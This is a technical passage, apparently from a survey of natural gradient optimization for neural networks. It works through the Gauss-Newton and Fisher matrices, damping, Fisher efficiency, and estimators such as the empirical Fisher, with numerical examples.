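Under gradient descent, the step in p goes about 39 times as far as the step in w at the smallest learning rate, and reducing the rate further doesn't change this ratio. The two natural gradient steps differ by 0.012 at a rate of 0.1 and by 0.00012 at a rate of 0.01. Dividing the rate by ten therefore makes the gap per step about 100 times smaller, but covering the same distance takes ten times as many steps. The accumulated gap shrinks in proportion to the learning rate and vanishes for infinitesimal steps.

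Finite steps lose the invariance because an optimizer moves in a straight line in its own parameters, and a straight line in w is generally a curve in p. Martens bounds the discrepancy for one step by ½K√P times the squared length of the step in the new parameters, where K bounds the second derivatives of the change of parameters. For an affine change, which multiplies by a fixed matrix and adds a constant, K is zero and the invariance is exact for steps of any size.

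Affine changes cover many practical cases. Ollivier gives the example of replacing the logistic nonlinearity with the hyperbolic tangent, which amounts to dividing the connection weights by 4 and shifting the offsets. Exchanging 0s and 1s in the input is also an affine change. He trained a network with no hidden layer, starting from zero weights, to reproduce a random string of 50 bits, three quarters of them 1s. Backpropagation learned this string faster than the same string with 0s and 1s exchanged, although the two tasks are equivalent.

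Large steps are the rule in practice, since users of the natural gradient usually set the learning rate close to 1. Song, Song and Ermon (2018), in *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance*, treat the usual update as a crude numerical solution of a differential equation whose exact solution is invariant. The error of this solution over a fixed stretch of training is proportional to the step size. They propose two improvements:

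- A midpoint method takes half a step, recomputes the gradient and the Fisher matrix there, and uses them for the full step. Its error is proportional to the square of the step size.
- A geodesic correction bends each step towards the shortest path between distributions. It approximates an update that is exactly invariant even for finite steps, again with an error proportional to the square of the step size. The correction normally requires solving a second linear system with the Fisher matrix, but a faster variant reuses the previous update and solves only one.

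Invariance doesn't imply fast training. Martens notes that the KL derivation gives no obvious reason why a natural gradient step should reduce the loss more than a gradient step of well-chosen length. His own explanation for fast training relies on the curvature of the loss.

### The Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian

The loss depends on the weights through the network output z, so its second derivatives have two sources. Let H_z be the C by C matrix of second derivatives of one example's loss with respect to z. Differentiating twice with the chain rule gives the Hessian

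H = (1/N) Σ [ JᵀH_z J + Σ_k (∂ℓ/∂z_k) ∇²z_k ],

where the outer sum runs over training examples, the inner sum runs over outputs and ∂ℓ/∂z_k is the derivative of that example's loss. The first term averages to the Gauss-Newton matrix G. It contains the curvature of the loss and treats the network as linear, so G is also exactly the Hessian that results from replacing the network with its linear approximation at the current weights. The second term contains the curvature of the network itself, and each output's curvature counts in proportion to how strongly the loss still pulls on that output. The original Gauss-Newton method applies to squared error, where H_z is the identity. Martens credits Schraudolph in 2002 with the general form for any convex loss.

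In the two-weight network z = w₁w₂x, with w₁ = 2, w₂ = 3 and x = 1, the output is 6. Suppose the target is 12 and the loss is half the squared error. The Jacobian is (3, 2), so the Gauss-Newton matrix G has rows (9, 6) and (6, 4), the same as the Fisher matrix of this network. The output's second derivative is 0 for each weight alone and 1 for the pair, and the loss derivative is 6 - 12 = -6, so the network term has rows (0, -6) and (-6, 0). Adding this term to G gives the Hessian, with rows (9, 0) and (0, 4).

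The network term vanishes if the network is linear in its weights, or if every loss derivative is zero because the network fits every example perfectly. For data with noisy labels, Martens gives a weaker condition, that the loss derivatives average to zero over the labels observed for each input. This is enough because the second derivatives of z don't depend on the label.

In networks with piecewise-linear activations, such as ReLU, the diagonal blocks of H and G, which pair each layer with itself, are equal wherever the second derivatives exist. With all other layers fixed, the output is a piecewise-linear function of one layer's weight matrix, so its second derivatives within that layer are zero and the network term adds nothing to these blocks. The entries 9 and 4 in the example above therefore agree. *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning* (2017) uses this structure to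 prove that such networks, trained with a convex loss, have no local maxima at points where the loss is differentiable. The blocks linking different layers can still be very different, and in the example they are 6 in G and 0 in H.

### When the Fisher and Gauss-Newton matrices are equal

The Fisher matrix is the average of JᵀF_z J and the Gauss-Newton matrix is the average of JᵀH_z J, so they are equal whenever the output Fisher F_z equals H_z. If the loss is -log p(y | z), H_z contains the second derivatives of -log p with respect to z at the observed label, and F_z contains their average over labels drawn from the model. F_z and H_z are therefore equal if these derivatives do not depend on the label.

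Martens identifies a large class of models with this property. They are the exponential families whose natural parameter is z, which means that

log p(y | z) = zᵀT(y) - log Z(z),

up to a term that depends only on y. T(y) is some function of the label, and Z(z) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The label appears only in a term that is linear in z, so it drops out when one differentiates twice.

The two standard kinds of output, Gaussian and softmax, both satisfy the condition. For Gaussian outputs with variance 1, H_z = F_z = I. For softmax outputs, the loss is -log p(y) = log Σ_k exp(z_k) - z_y. The second term is linear in z, so H_z is the Hessian of the first term, diag(p) - ppᵀ, which is the output Fisher derived earlier.

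The equality depends on where the network ends and the loss begins. If the softmax belongs to the network, so that its outputs are probabilities, the loss is the negative log of the output for the observed label. The Fisher matrix doesn't change, but the Gauss-Newton matrix becomes the empirical Fisher, the average outer product of the score at the observed label with itself. Schraudolph recommended putting as much of the computation as possible in the loss while keeping it convex, because the Gauss-Newton matrix keeps the second derivatives of the loss and discards those of the network.

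A network that predicts both the mean and the variance of a Gaussian fails the condition. Let z₁ be the predicted mean and z₂ the logarithm of the predicted variance. Up to a constant, the loss is

½z₂ + (y - z₁)² / (2 exp(z₂)).

Let e = y - z₁ be the prediction error. Then H_z is exp(-z₂) times the matrix with rows (1, e) and (e, e²/2). This matrix has determinant -e²/2, which is negative whenever the label differs from the predicted mean, so H_z then has one negative eigenvalue. In Martens's example, with e = 2 and z₂ = 0, the eigenvalues are about 3.56 and -0.56. The loss isn't convex in z, so there is no valid Gauss-Newton matrix.

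The Fisher matrix still exists in this case. Over labels drawn from the model, e averages to zero and e² averages to exp(z₂), so F_z is diagonal with entries exp(-z₂) and ½. Another method is to convert the two outputs into the Gaussian's natural parameters, the mean divided by the variance and -1 divided by twice the variance, and compute the Gauss-Newton matrix from those. Martens shows that both methods give the same curvature matrix for the weights. He suggests the Fisher matrix as a general replacement for the Gauss-Newton matrix when a loss comes from a probability distribution but is not convex in z.

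### Why not use the Hessian itself

The Hessian gives the best quadratic approximation to the loss near the current weights, but in neural networks it often has negative eigenvalues. Newton's method moves to the point where the gradient of this approximation is zero, which is not a minimum if any eigenvalue is negative. Avoiding this problem is a reason to discard part of the Hessian.

The two-weight network has this problem if its target is 20 instead of 12. The loss derivative becomes -14, and the Hessian has rows (9, -8) and (-8, 4), with eigenvalues of about 14.9 and -1.9. The Newton step is (-14, -21), which takes the weights to (-12, -18) and the output from 6 to 216, so the loss rises from 98 to 19,208. The Gauss-Newton step, computed with the pseudoinverse, takes the output to about 26.96, and the loss falls to about 24.

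Even where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, Newton's step can be too long, because the loss can start rising again sooner than the quadratic approximation predicts. With the target back at 12, the step is (2, 3), which doubles both weights and takes the output to 24. The loss rises from 18 to 72, although the approximation predicted a fall to -18, which is impossible for a squared error. The Gauss-Newton approximation is the squared error of a linear model, so it is never negative. Martens cites a 2011 result by Chen that, for a single output, the Gauss-Newton matrix is the only one whose quadratic approximation is non-negative and vanishes on a subspace with one dimension fewer than the parameter space.

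G has no negative eigenvalues for any convex loss, because vᵀGv is an average of terms (Jv)ᵀH_z(Jv), none of which is negative. Martens gives several further reasons to prefer it, and labels them as speculation:

- Negative curvature cannot last. The loss is convex in z and bounded below, so it must eventually curve upwards along any direction, whereas positive curvature at worst underestimates the eventual rise.
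- The network term is likely to be unstable. Its sign depends on which side of the target each prediction lies, and on whether each hidden unit is in a convex or concave part of its nonlinearity. Both can flip from one update to the next.
- A small batch estimates G more reliably, because the contributions of different examples are all positive semidefinite and cannot cancel.
- Very wide networks stay close to their linear approximation throughout training under certain conditions, and the discarded term then matters little.

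Martens cites experiments by three groups as evidence that Gauss-Newton methods train networks better than methods based on the full Hessian, and *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2025) cites largely the same work. Martens acknowledges that his own convergence bounds, which assume a quadratic loss, can't explain this result because they always improve if the Hessian replaces the Gauss-Newton matrix G.

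*Error whitening* (2026) argues that the explanation should not start from the Hessian. It defines the matrix JᵀJ independently of the loss and applies its inverse to the gradient of any loss. For squared error this is the ordinary Gauss-Newton method, but for softmax outputs JᵀJ differs from the Fisher matrix because it omits F_z. Martens's reinterpretation of the natural gradient also relies on changes in the outputs. For each example, the loss alone determines an ideal change in z, which for squared error is y - z. The natural gradient step is the weight change whose linearized effect on the outputs best fits these ideal changes across all examples, in a least-squares sense with errors weighted by F_z. This interpretation does not require G to resemble H.

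A low training loss doesn't guarantee that the Gauss-Newton matrix G is close to the Hessian H in flat directions. *Gauss-Newton Accuracy and Indefinite Hessians* (2026) studies least-squares problems with a small ridge penalty, a multiple of the squared length of the weights. Under certain smoothness assumptions, the same low-loss region contains minimizers where G is accurate and a point where H has a negative eigenvalue and the relative curvature error is at least 15/8. The error arises in directions in the Jacobian's null space. There the penalty supplies all of G's curvature, and even a small contribution from the network's second derivatives, which G omits, can outweigh it.

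### Damping and trust regions

If F equals G, the natural gradient step with a learning rate of 1 minimizes the quadratic approximation

M(δ) = ℓ + ∇ℓᵀδ + ½δᵀFδ.

This gives a natural scale for the learning rate, which the KL derivation does not provide. However, the approximation holds only near the current weights, and dividing by a tiny eigenvalue can produce a very large step. Suppose the gradient has a component of 0.01 along each of two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 100 and 0.001. At a learning rate of 1, the natural gradient step moves the weights by 0.0001 along the first eigenvector and by 10 along the second. Reducing the learning rate until the second component is safe would shrink the first by the same factor, although it was already safe.

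Damping limits the long component alone. It adds a penalty of ½τ times the squared length of δ to M, which changes the step to

δ = -(F + τI)⁻¹∇ℓ.

Each gradient component is divided by λ + τ instead of λ. With τ = 0.1, the short component in the example stays at about 0.0001 and the long one falls from 10 to about 0.1. Damping barely changes the step along directions with eigenvalues far above τ, while the step along directions with eigenvalues far below τ is close to gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/τ. The damped matrix is always invertible, and as τ approaches zero the step approaches the pseudoinverse step.

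A trust region achieves the same thing by forbidding steps longer than a chosen radius. Minimizing M within that radius again gives a damped step, where τ is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint. *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) instead starts from the damped step and implicitly defines the radius as its length. Attar and colleagues limit both the length of the weight change and the change in the model's distribution. The damping strength is then the ratio of the two multipliers, and they caution that 1/τ is not an exact trust-region radius.

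For the two-weight network with target 12, the gradient is -6 times the Jacobian, or (-18, -12), and the only non-zero eigenvalue of F is 13.

| Update | Change in (w₁, w₂) | New output | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 6 | 18 |
| Gradient descent, rate 0.1 | (1.8, 1.2) | 15.96 | 7.84 |
| Natural gradient, pseudoinverse | (1.385, 0.923) | 13.28 | 0.82 |
| Natural gradient, damping 1 | (1.286, 0.857) | 12.67 | 0.23 |
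| Newton | (2, 3) | 24 | 72 |

With only one training example, gradient descent and both natural gradient steps point in the same direction, (3, 2), and differ only in length. The undamped step multiplies the gradient by 1/13 and the damped one by 1/14. Under the linear approximation, the undamped step would bring the output to exactly 12. The actual output is 13.28 because it also contains the product of the two weight changes, 1.385 × 0.923 = 1.28. A model with the product w₁w₂ as its single weight would reach 12 exactly, so the finite step is not invariant to parameterization. Damping helps here only by shortening the step, and a damping strength of about 2.35 would hit the target.

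A second undamped step reaches 12.03. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 instead falls to 5.76 and then rises to 15.39. It cannot converge, because the large eigenvalue at any solution is w₁² + w₂², which is at least 24 when w₁w₂ = 12. Convergence would require a learning rate below 2/24, or about 0.083.

No fixed damping strength suits a whole training run, because the region where M is accurate changes. The Levenberg-Marquardt rule adjusts τ by comparing the actual fall in the loss with the fall predicted by M. It raises τ if the loss falls much less than predicted and lowers it if the prediction was good. In the example, the undamped natural gradient step achieves 95% of its predicted reduction, so the rule would keep the damping low. For Newton's step, the predicted fall was 36 but the loss rose by 54, so the rule would raise τ sharply. Attar and colleagues note that common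 schedules use strong damping early in training and less near convergence.

*Scalable Levenberg-Marquardt Training Framework for Deep Learning* (2026) points out that many studies confuse Levenberg's damping with Marquardt's. Levenberg's adds a multiple of the identity to JᵀJ, whereas Marquardt's adds a multiple of the diagonal of JᵀJ, so that parameters with higher curvature receive more damping. If one changes the units of individual weights, Marquardt's diagonal rescales along with the matrix and the step stays equivalent. The identity doesn't rescale, so Levenberg's damping breaks invariance even to affine changes of the parameters. In Ollivier's experiments, networks with logistic and hyperbolic tangent units started from equivalent weights and drifted apart after about a dozen updates because of this, though their overall performance stayed the same.

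Martens regards damping as essential rather than a numerical safeguard. He reports that in his earlier Hessian-free method, damped updates with a learning rate of 1 made much more progress than undamped updates rescaled to their best length. Unlike Martens, Ollivier argues that natural gradient descent is not really a second-order method, because the Fisher matrix depends on the network and not on the objective. Both views fit the same formula, but only the analogy with second-order methods explains why a step length near 1 makes sense and why it needs damping.

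### Fisher efficiency

Amari's best-known theoretical result concerns training on a stream of examples, each used once. The Cramér-Rao bound says that no unbiased estimate of the parameters from k examples can have a covariance smaller than F⁻¹/k. An estimator that attains this bound as k grows is Fisher efficient. Amari proved that the update

θ_(t+1) = θ_t - (1/t) F⁻¹∇ℓ_t,

where ∇ℓ_t is the gradient for example t alone, is Fisher efficient. A single pass through the data then gives asymptotically the same accuracy as the best method that can keep and revisit every example.

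Estimating the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1 is the simplest case. The Fisher information is 1 and the gradient is θ_t - y_t, so the natural-gradient update with step size 1/t produces the running average of the observations. After k observations, this average has variance 1/k, the smallest possible. Ordinary gradient descent with the same step sizes can do far worse. If the curvature is 0.1 instead of 1, the starting error shrinks roughly as k^(-0.1), so reducing it tenfold takes several billion examples.

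Martens notes that the proof assumes training converges to the global optimum, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network, although a good local optimum may serve nearly as well. The proof also requires the Fisher matrix over the whole training distribution at every update, even though each gradient uses one example, so it does not cover methods that estimate the matrix from small batches.

The model must also be able to reproduce the data distribution exactly, a condition called realizability, which makes the Fisher matrix equal to the Hessian at the optimum. A finite training set can violate this condition, since a large enough network may fit every example perfectly and converge faster than the bound allows. Martens observes that any such extra speed on the training set amounts to overfitting. Amari states the result for the error in the parameters, and Martens converts it into an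 expected excess loss of about P/(2k), where P is the number of parameters.

The most serious limitation is that plain stochastic gradient descent can attain the same accuracy if the weights are averaged over all the updates, as Polyak and Juditsky showed in 1992. For a quadratic loss with constant gradient noise, Martens bounds the excess loss of the averaged weights after k updates by the sum of a noise term, which falls as 1/k, and a term for the starting point, which falls as 1/k². The preconditioner has no effect on the noise term in the limit. A larger step along some direction amplifies the noise there, but it also makes successive weights less correlated, so averaging removes more of the noise, and the two effects cancel.

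The starting-point term depends on the preconditioner. Suppose a quadratic loss has curvatures 100 and 1, and the starting error is 1 along the flat direction. With single-example gradients in the realizable case, the noise term is about 1/k after k updates. Under averaged gradient descent at the highest rate the bound allows, the starting-point term is about 5,000/k², so it exceeds the noise term for the first 5,000 updates. Preconditioning with the exact curvature reduces it to about 0.5/k², which is below the noise term from the first update. Larger batches reduce only the noise, so the starting-point term stays larger for longer. With batches of 100 examples, it exceeds the noise term for about 500,000 updates under averaged gradient descent and about 50 under the preconditioned method.

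## Estimating the Fisher matrix from samples

Amari's efficiency result assumes the exact Fisher matrix, but practical methods have to estimate it. The estimate depends on which inputs they average over and where the labels for those inputs come from. Papers often confuse these two choices because some use "empirical" to describe the inputs and others use it to describe the labels. Using fewer inputs mostly makes the estimate noisier, but drawing the labels from the wrong distribution gives an estimate of a different matrix.

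### Two meanings of "empirical"

Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, trace the confusion to two research communities.

| Inputs | Labels | Name in statistics | Name in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole distribution | From the model | Fisher | none in common use |
| Training set | From the model | Empirical Fisher | Fisher |
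| Training set | Observed | none in common use | Empirical Fisher |

Karakida and colleagues use "empirical FIM" as statisticians do, to mean the training-set Fisher with labels from the model. The objections to what machine learning researchers call the empirical Fisher therefore don't apply to their results.

The number of inputs an estimate needs depends on its use. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) uses a K-FAC estimate of the Fisher matrix to estimate the uncertainty of detections from CenterPoint, an object detector. When the matrix was estimated from 5% or 10% of the training set, two of the three measures of how well the uncertainty matched the errors stayed about the same, and the third dropped more noticeably.

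A small sample can also miss some parameters. Sun (2026), in *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds*, computed the diagonal of the Fisher matrix for the language model RoBERTa-base on 8,192 inputs. In the embedding layer, which stores a vector for each token in the vocabulary, 58% of the diagonal entries were exactly zero because many tokens never occurred in the sample.

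### Three sources of labels

For a classifier, the average over the model's labels is a finite sum, so one can compute the training-set Fisher exactly:

F = (1/N) Σ_n Σ_c p(c | x_n) u(x_n, c) u(x_n, c)ᵀ,

where n runs over inputs and c over classes. Like Ollivier's method, this requires C backward passes per input. For a network with 100 classes, Sun's 8,192 inputs need 819,200 passes, against 8,192 for an ordinary gradient.

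The Monte Carlo estimate replaces the sum over classes with one or more labels drawn at random from the model's prediction. It is unbiased, so its average over many draws approaches the exact sum. The labels must be drawn again after every weight update, because the update changes the predictions.

The empirical Fisher has the same form as a Monte Carlo estimate with one draw, except that it takes the label from the dataset instead of sampling it from the model.

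A logistic unit with input x = 1 that predicts the label 1 with probability p = 0.9 shows the difference. Its Fisher information is p(1 - p) = 0.09 and its score is y - p. The label 1 therefore gives an estimate of 0.1² = 0.01 and the label 0 gives 0.9² = 0.81. Neither is close to 0.09, but their average under the model's own probabilities is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.

The estimate from a single label drawn from the model is thus right on average but noisy. Its standard deviation is 0.24, almost three times the true value, and averaging about 710 draws reduces it to 10% of the true value.

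Observed labels usually have a different average. If a fraction q of the labels observed for this input are 1, the average is

q(1 - q) + (q - p)²,

which is the variance of the observed labels plus the squared error of the prediction. It equals 0.09 if q = 0.9. If every observed label is 1, it is 0.01, nine times too small, and if half of them are, it is 0.41, more than four times too large. Collecting more data only brings the estimate closer to the wrong number. Soen and Sun (2024), in *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators*, prove the general version, in which the covariance of the labels under the data replaces q(1 - q) and an outer product replaces the squared error.

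The empirical Fisher takes less computation than an estimate from one sampled label only when the gradients for the observed labels are already available. Martens calls it essentially free because training already computes those gradients. In that setting, a sampled label needs one extra backward pass. Kunstner and colleagues counter that a single sampled label gives an unbiased estimate with the same computation, which is true when both estimates are computed from scratch. They suspect that people avoid sampling because deep learning libraries lack convenient implementations. Dangel and colleagues claim a saving only over Monte Carlo estimates with more than one draw.

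### Noise in the two unbiased estimators

The Fisher matrix can be written as F = E[u uᵀ], where u = ∇ log p is the score, or as F = -E[∇² log p]. Averaging either u uᵀ or -∇² log p over samples with labels drawn from the model therefore gives an unbiased estimate of F. Soen and Sun compare the variances of the two estimators for each diagonal entry.

The comparison is simplest for Gaussian outputs with variance 1. Let z' and z'' be the first and second derivatives of the output vector with respect to one weight, and let r = y - z be the noise in the sampled label. The true entry is ‖z'‖². For a single label, the outer product gives (rᵀz')², and the second derivative gives ‖z'‖² - rᵀz''. With S labels for the same input, the variances are

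- outer product: 2‖z'‖⁴ / S
- second derivative: ‖z''‖² / S.

With one label, the outer product therefore has a standard deviation of √2 times the true value for any network. The noise of the second derivative depends on how strongly the output curves as the weight changes, and it is zero if the output is linear in that weight. The output is always linear in the last layer's weights, and there the second-derivative estimator has no label noise for softmax outputs either. In the logistic example, it gives p(1 - p) = 0.09 for both labels.

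In the two-weight network z = w₁w₂x, with w₁ = 2, w₂ = 3 and x = 1, the true Fisher matrix has rows (9, 6) and (6, 4). The outer-product estimate multiplies every entry by r², so its value for the entry 9 has a standard deviation of about 12.7. The second-derivative estimate gives 9 and 4 exactly and 6 - r for the off-diagonal entries, with a standard deviation of 1. However, it has a negative eigenvalue whenever r is negative, which happens in half of all draws, while an average of outer products never has one.

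In hidden layers, the second derivative can be noisier than the outer product. Soen and Sun measured the variance of both on a network with four weight layers and sigmoid units, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, drawing 5,000 labels per input. The outer product had the smaller variance in the first three layers. In the last layer its variance was the largest in the whole network, while that of the second derivative was zero. Their upper bounds on the variance were about 50 times too high for the outer product in the first layer and 10 times too high for the second derivative.

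Soen and Sun recommend choosing the estimator separately for each layer. Second derivatives require a lot of computation and memory in early layers, but have a simple closed form in the last two. Soen and Sun rule out the second derivative for ReLU networks because its formula assumes smooth activations. This seems stricter than necessary, because the formula holds wherever the network is twice differentiable in its weights, and for a given input that is true at almost all weights.

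For softmax outputs, the noise from sampling labels goes to zero as the model becomes certain, but the Fisher information goes to zero faster, so the relative error grows. In the logistic example, the standard deviation of the outer product is 2.7 times the true Fisher information at p = 0.9 and 9.8 times at p = 0.99.

If the inputs are a random sample as well, the variance of a diagonal entry has two parts:

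(1/N) × (variance of the exact entry across inputs + average label variance per input).

Drawing more labels per input reduces only the part of the variance that comes from sampling labels. Suppose x = 1 for every input, and the model predicts p = 0.9 for half of the inputs and p = 0.5 for the other half. The exact Fisher values for the two kinds of input are 0.09 and 0.25, which have a variance of 0.0064. The label variances are 0.0576 and 0, which average 0.0288. An estimate from ten labels for a single input has a total variance of 0.0093, while an estimate from one label for each of ten inputs has a variance of 0.0035. It is therefore better to use each backward pass on a new input while any remain.

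Estimating the Fisher matrix's eigenvalues takes far more samples than estimating single entries. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) samples labels from the model to avoid contamination by the training error, and requires at least 100 samples per dimension of the parameter block it studies. At that rate, a layer with a million weights would need 100 million samples.

### One random backward pass for a whole batch

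A Monte Carlo estimate needs a separate score for every input. Sun proposes an unbiased estimator that needs only one backward pass for a whole batch, based on Hutchinson's trace method, which uses random signs to estimate the trace of a matrix. It works as follows:

1. For each input n and class c, draw a random sign ξ_nc, which is +1 or -1 with equal probability.
2. Compute the number h = Σ_n Σ_c ξ_nc √p(c | x_n) log p(c | x_n, θ), treating the square roots as constants.
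3. Backpropagate once from h to get a vector v, and use v vᵀ as the estimate.

The vector v is the sum of all the scores, each multiplied by √p and by its random sign, so v vᵀ contains one term for every pair of scores. The product of the two signs averages to zero for two different scores and is always 1 for a score paired with itself. The average of v vᵀ is therefore the sum of p u uᵀ over all inputs and classes, which is the exact Fisher matrix summed over the batch.

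For the logistic unit with p = 0.9, v is 0.095 ξ₁ - 0.285 ξ₀. Its square is 0.036 if ξ₁ and ξ₀ have the same sign and 0.144 if they differ. The mean is again 0.09, but the standard deviation is 0.054, compared with 0.24 for a sampled label.

Sun proves that, in general, the standard deviation of an estimated diagonal entry is at most √2 times the entry's true value. He contrasts this with Monte Carlo sampling of inputs, whose relative error has no such limit. His example is a single unit with a weight near zero, so that p is about 0.5 and the Fisher information is about a quarter of the average of x². If the inputs have a heavy-tailed distribution, rare large values dominate this average, and a sample can miss them. The √2 bound covers only the inputs in the batch, so it doesn't rule out this error when the batch happens to contain no large values.

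Each draw of the estimator gives a rank-1 matrix, and a larger batch doesn't generally make the estimate more accurate, because the cross terms between inputs grow along with the sum. Averaging over batches with separate signs does improve accuracy. With J similar batches, the relative standard deviation is at most about √(2/J), or 0.125 for 128 batches. During training, one could instead keep a running average of the estimates from successive steps, assuming the weights change slowly. The squared length of v is also an unbiased estimate of the sum of the eigenvalues. Martens mentions earlier estimators based on random signs, from 2011 and 2012.

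Sun also derives deterministic bounds by replacing the output Fisher, diag(p) - p pᵀ, with simpler matrices. Dropping p pᵀ gives an upper bound on F, and keeping only the k largest eigenvalues of the output Fisher gives a lower bound. For any direction d, dᵀFd lies between the values from the two bounds. For outputs 2, 1 and 0, the eigenvalues of the output Fisher are 0, 0.119 and 0.371, so the lower bound with k = 1 keeps 0.371.

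The lower bound becomes exact as the predictions approach certainty, but the upper bound generally doesn't. In the logistic example the upper bound is 0.9, ten times the true value. The lower bound is exact even with k = 1, because with two classes the output Fisher has only one non-zero eigenvalue.

The random-sign trick also works for both bounds, and the resulting estimators take one backward pass too but are biased. Sun compared them with the exact diagonal on six tasks. The table shows the average relative error over all parameters, where 0.2 means a typical deviation of 20%.

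| Task | Classes | Empirical Fisher | Random signs, unbiased | Random signs, upper bound | Random signs, lower bound (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment), fine-tuned | 2 | 1.15 | 0.18 | 341 | 0.05 |
| MNLI (inference), fine-tuned | 3 | 53.9 | 0.16 | 8.36 | 0.11 |
| DBpedia (topics), new output layer | 14 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| SpeechCommands (audio), new output layer | 12 | 56.8 | 0.17 | 7.4 | 0.39 |
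| CIFAR-100 (images), ResNet-50, new output layer | 100 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100, EfficientNet-B0, new output layer | 100 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.98 |

The unbiased estimator has an error between 0.11 and 0.22 on every task and runs about as fast as the empirical Fisher. The lower bound is more accurate on the two fine-tuned models, where a few directions dominate the output Fisher, but useless on CIFAR-100. The empirical Fisher does well on CIFAR-100, probably because a new output layer predicts nearly equal probabilities for all 100 classes, so labels spread evenly over the classes resemble samples from the model. It is off by a factor of more than 50 on MNLI and SpeechCommands. These errors are averages of ratios, so a few parameters with tiny true values could account for much of the error. Sun did not test the estimators inside an optimizer.

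### The case against the empirical Fisher

Kunstner and colleagues reject the two usual arguments for the empirical Fisher, that it is itself a Gauss-Newton matrix and that it approaches the Fisher matrix near a minimum.

The Gauss-Newton matrix does, as before, become the empirical Fisher if the network outputs probabilities. For squared error, this means writing the loss as the negative logarithm of an exponential. The two functions cancel, but the Gauss-Newton matrix then keeps the curvature of the logarithm and discards that of the exponential. For a single output with error e_n on example n, the two matrices are

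- Fisher: the average of ∇z_n ∇z_nᵀ
- empirical Fisher: the average of e_n² ∇z_n ∇z_nᵀ.

As the fit improves, the Fisher matrix approaches the Hessian, while the empirical Fisher approaches zero. Kunstner and colleagues propose accepting a split into network and loss only if the derivative of the loss can reach zero. This rules out -log b as the loss, because b is a probability and so the derivative, -1/b, is never zero.

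The factor e_n² distorts the step most when some examples fit better than others. Suppose a linear model has two weights and two training examples, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its predictions exceed the targets by 10 and 0.1. The gradient, summed over the examples, is (10, 0.1). The Fisher matrix is the identity, so one natural gradient step with learning rate 1 removes both errors. The empirical Fisher has 100 and 0.01 on its diagonal. Dividing the gradient by these entries gives the step (0.1, 10), which changes the errors to 9.9 and -9.9 and raises the loss from 50 to 98.

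Kunstner and colleagues show the same distortion in fitting a straight line by least squares, where the empirical Fisher gives worse updates than plain gradient descent. They also tested damped updates on small real datasets, and on one classification task, a1a, the empirical Fisher was a good substitute for the Fisher. On another, BreastCancer, its updates had the right direction but the wrong length. On the Boston regression task, its updates pointed almost opposite to the natural gradient.

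The argument about minima holds only if the model can reproduce the true distribution of the labels and there is enough data for training to find that solution. Kunstner and colleagues fitted logistic regression to data that violate its assumptions, and the empirical Fisher was badly wrong even at the minimum. Accuracy did not reveal the problem, since these models classified at least 85% of examples correctly, compared with 73% for the model whose assumptions held. A large network can reproduce the true distribution, but it usually has so many parameters that it fits the training labels almost perfectly. The individual gradients are then close to zero, and so is the empirical Fisher, while the Hessian generally isn't.

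Martens reduces the problem to one parameter. Let the loss be ½θ², which is the squared error of a model that outputs θ when the target is 0. The gradient is θ, the Fisher information is 1 and the empirical Fisher is θ². The two updates with learning rate η are

- Fisher: θ ← (1 - η)θ
- empirical Fisher: θ ← θ - η/θ.

The Fisher update shrinks θ by a constant factor for any η between 0 and 2. The empirical Fisher update takes longer steps as θ approaches the minimum. With η = 0.1, it moves θ from 0.1 to -0.9. Raising θ² to a power between ½ and 1 before dividing helps only if the power is below 1 and the learning rate decays to zero, and θ then converges no faster than the learning rate decays. Martens concedes that noisy gradients in real training rule out the Fisher update's fast convergence anyway. He still wants a method that would work well without noise, because large batches come close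 to that case.

Martens also points out that the empirical Fisher has rank at most N, because it adds one outer product per example, while the training-set Fisher of a softmax classifier has rank at most N(C - 1). He counts the lower rank as a practical advantage because it makes the diagonal and the blocks easier to compute. A Monte Carlo estimate with one label per input also has rank at most N.

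The use of the empirical Fisher in place of the true Fisher often goes unnoticed. According to Kunstner and colleagues, others have reimplemented K-FAC with the empirical Fisher, although its inventors used the true one. They worry more about research that uses the empirical Fisher in place of the Hessian to study how networks train, because there the error leads to false conclusions, not just slow training.

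### Why people still use it

The empirical Fisher takes little extra computation beyond the gradient and, as Martens notes, can also be used with losses that involve no probabilistic model. It transforms in the same way as the Fisher matrix under a change of parameters, so small steps that use it are still approximately invariant to such changes.

Papers still justify the empirical Fisher as an approximation to the true Fisher. *Complete-SVD* (2026), a method for compressing language models, replaces the model's predicted distribution with one that puts all the probability on the correct label, on the grounds that this label matters most for the loss. When the model is confident and right, the absolute error is small, but the relative error grows with confidence, and an optimizer that inverts the matrix is sensitive to relative error. For a logistic unit with input x = 1 that gives probability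 p to the correct label, the empirical Fisher is (1 - p)² and the true Fisher is p(1 - p), so their ratio is 1/9 at p = 0.9 and 1/99 at p = 0.99.

The approximation does work for some models. *Affect and Effect* (2026) classifies emotions from recordings of brain activity and finds that the empirical Fisher converges to the Fisher matrix as the sample grows, which takes about 500 samples. This convergence also requires the model's predictions to roughly match the frequencies of the labels. Otherwise, the estimate would converge to something else.

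Kunstner and colleagues offer a defence that doesn't rely on curvature. The empirical Fisher can be written as

(covariance of the single-example gradients) + ∇ℓ ∇ℓᵀ,

so it measures how much the gradients of different examples disagree. Dividing by it shortens the steps in noisy directions, which may explain why methods based on it often train well. They present this only as a possible explanation, because the exact matrix requires the gradients of all examples, and it isn't obvious how to estimate it usefully from a small batch.

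Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients, which is close to the diagonal of the empirical Fisher, but divides the update by the square root of this average. The square root keeps the steps from growing as the gradient shrinks, and also takes Adam further from the natural gradient. Shampoo and its relatives use second moments of gradients in a similar way.

### Rescaling the empirical Fisher

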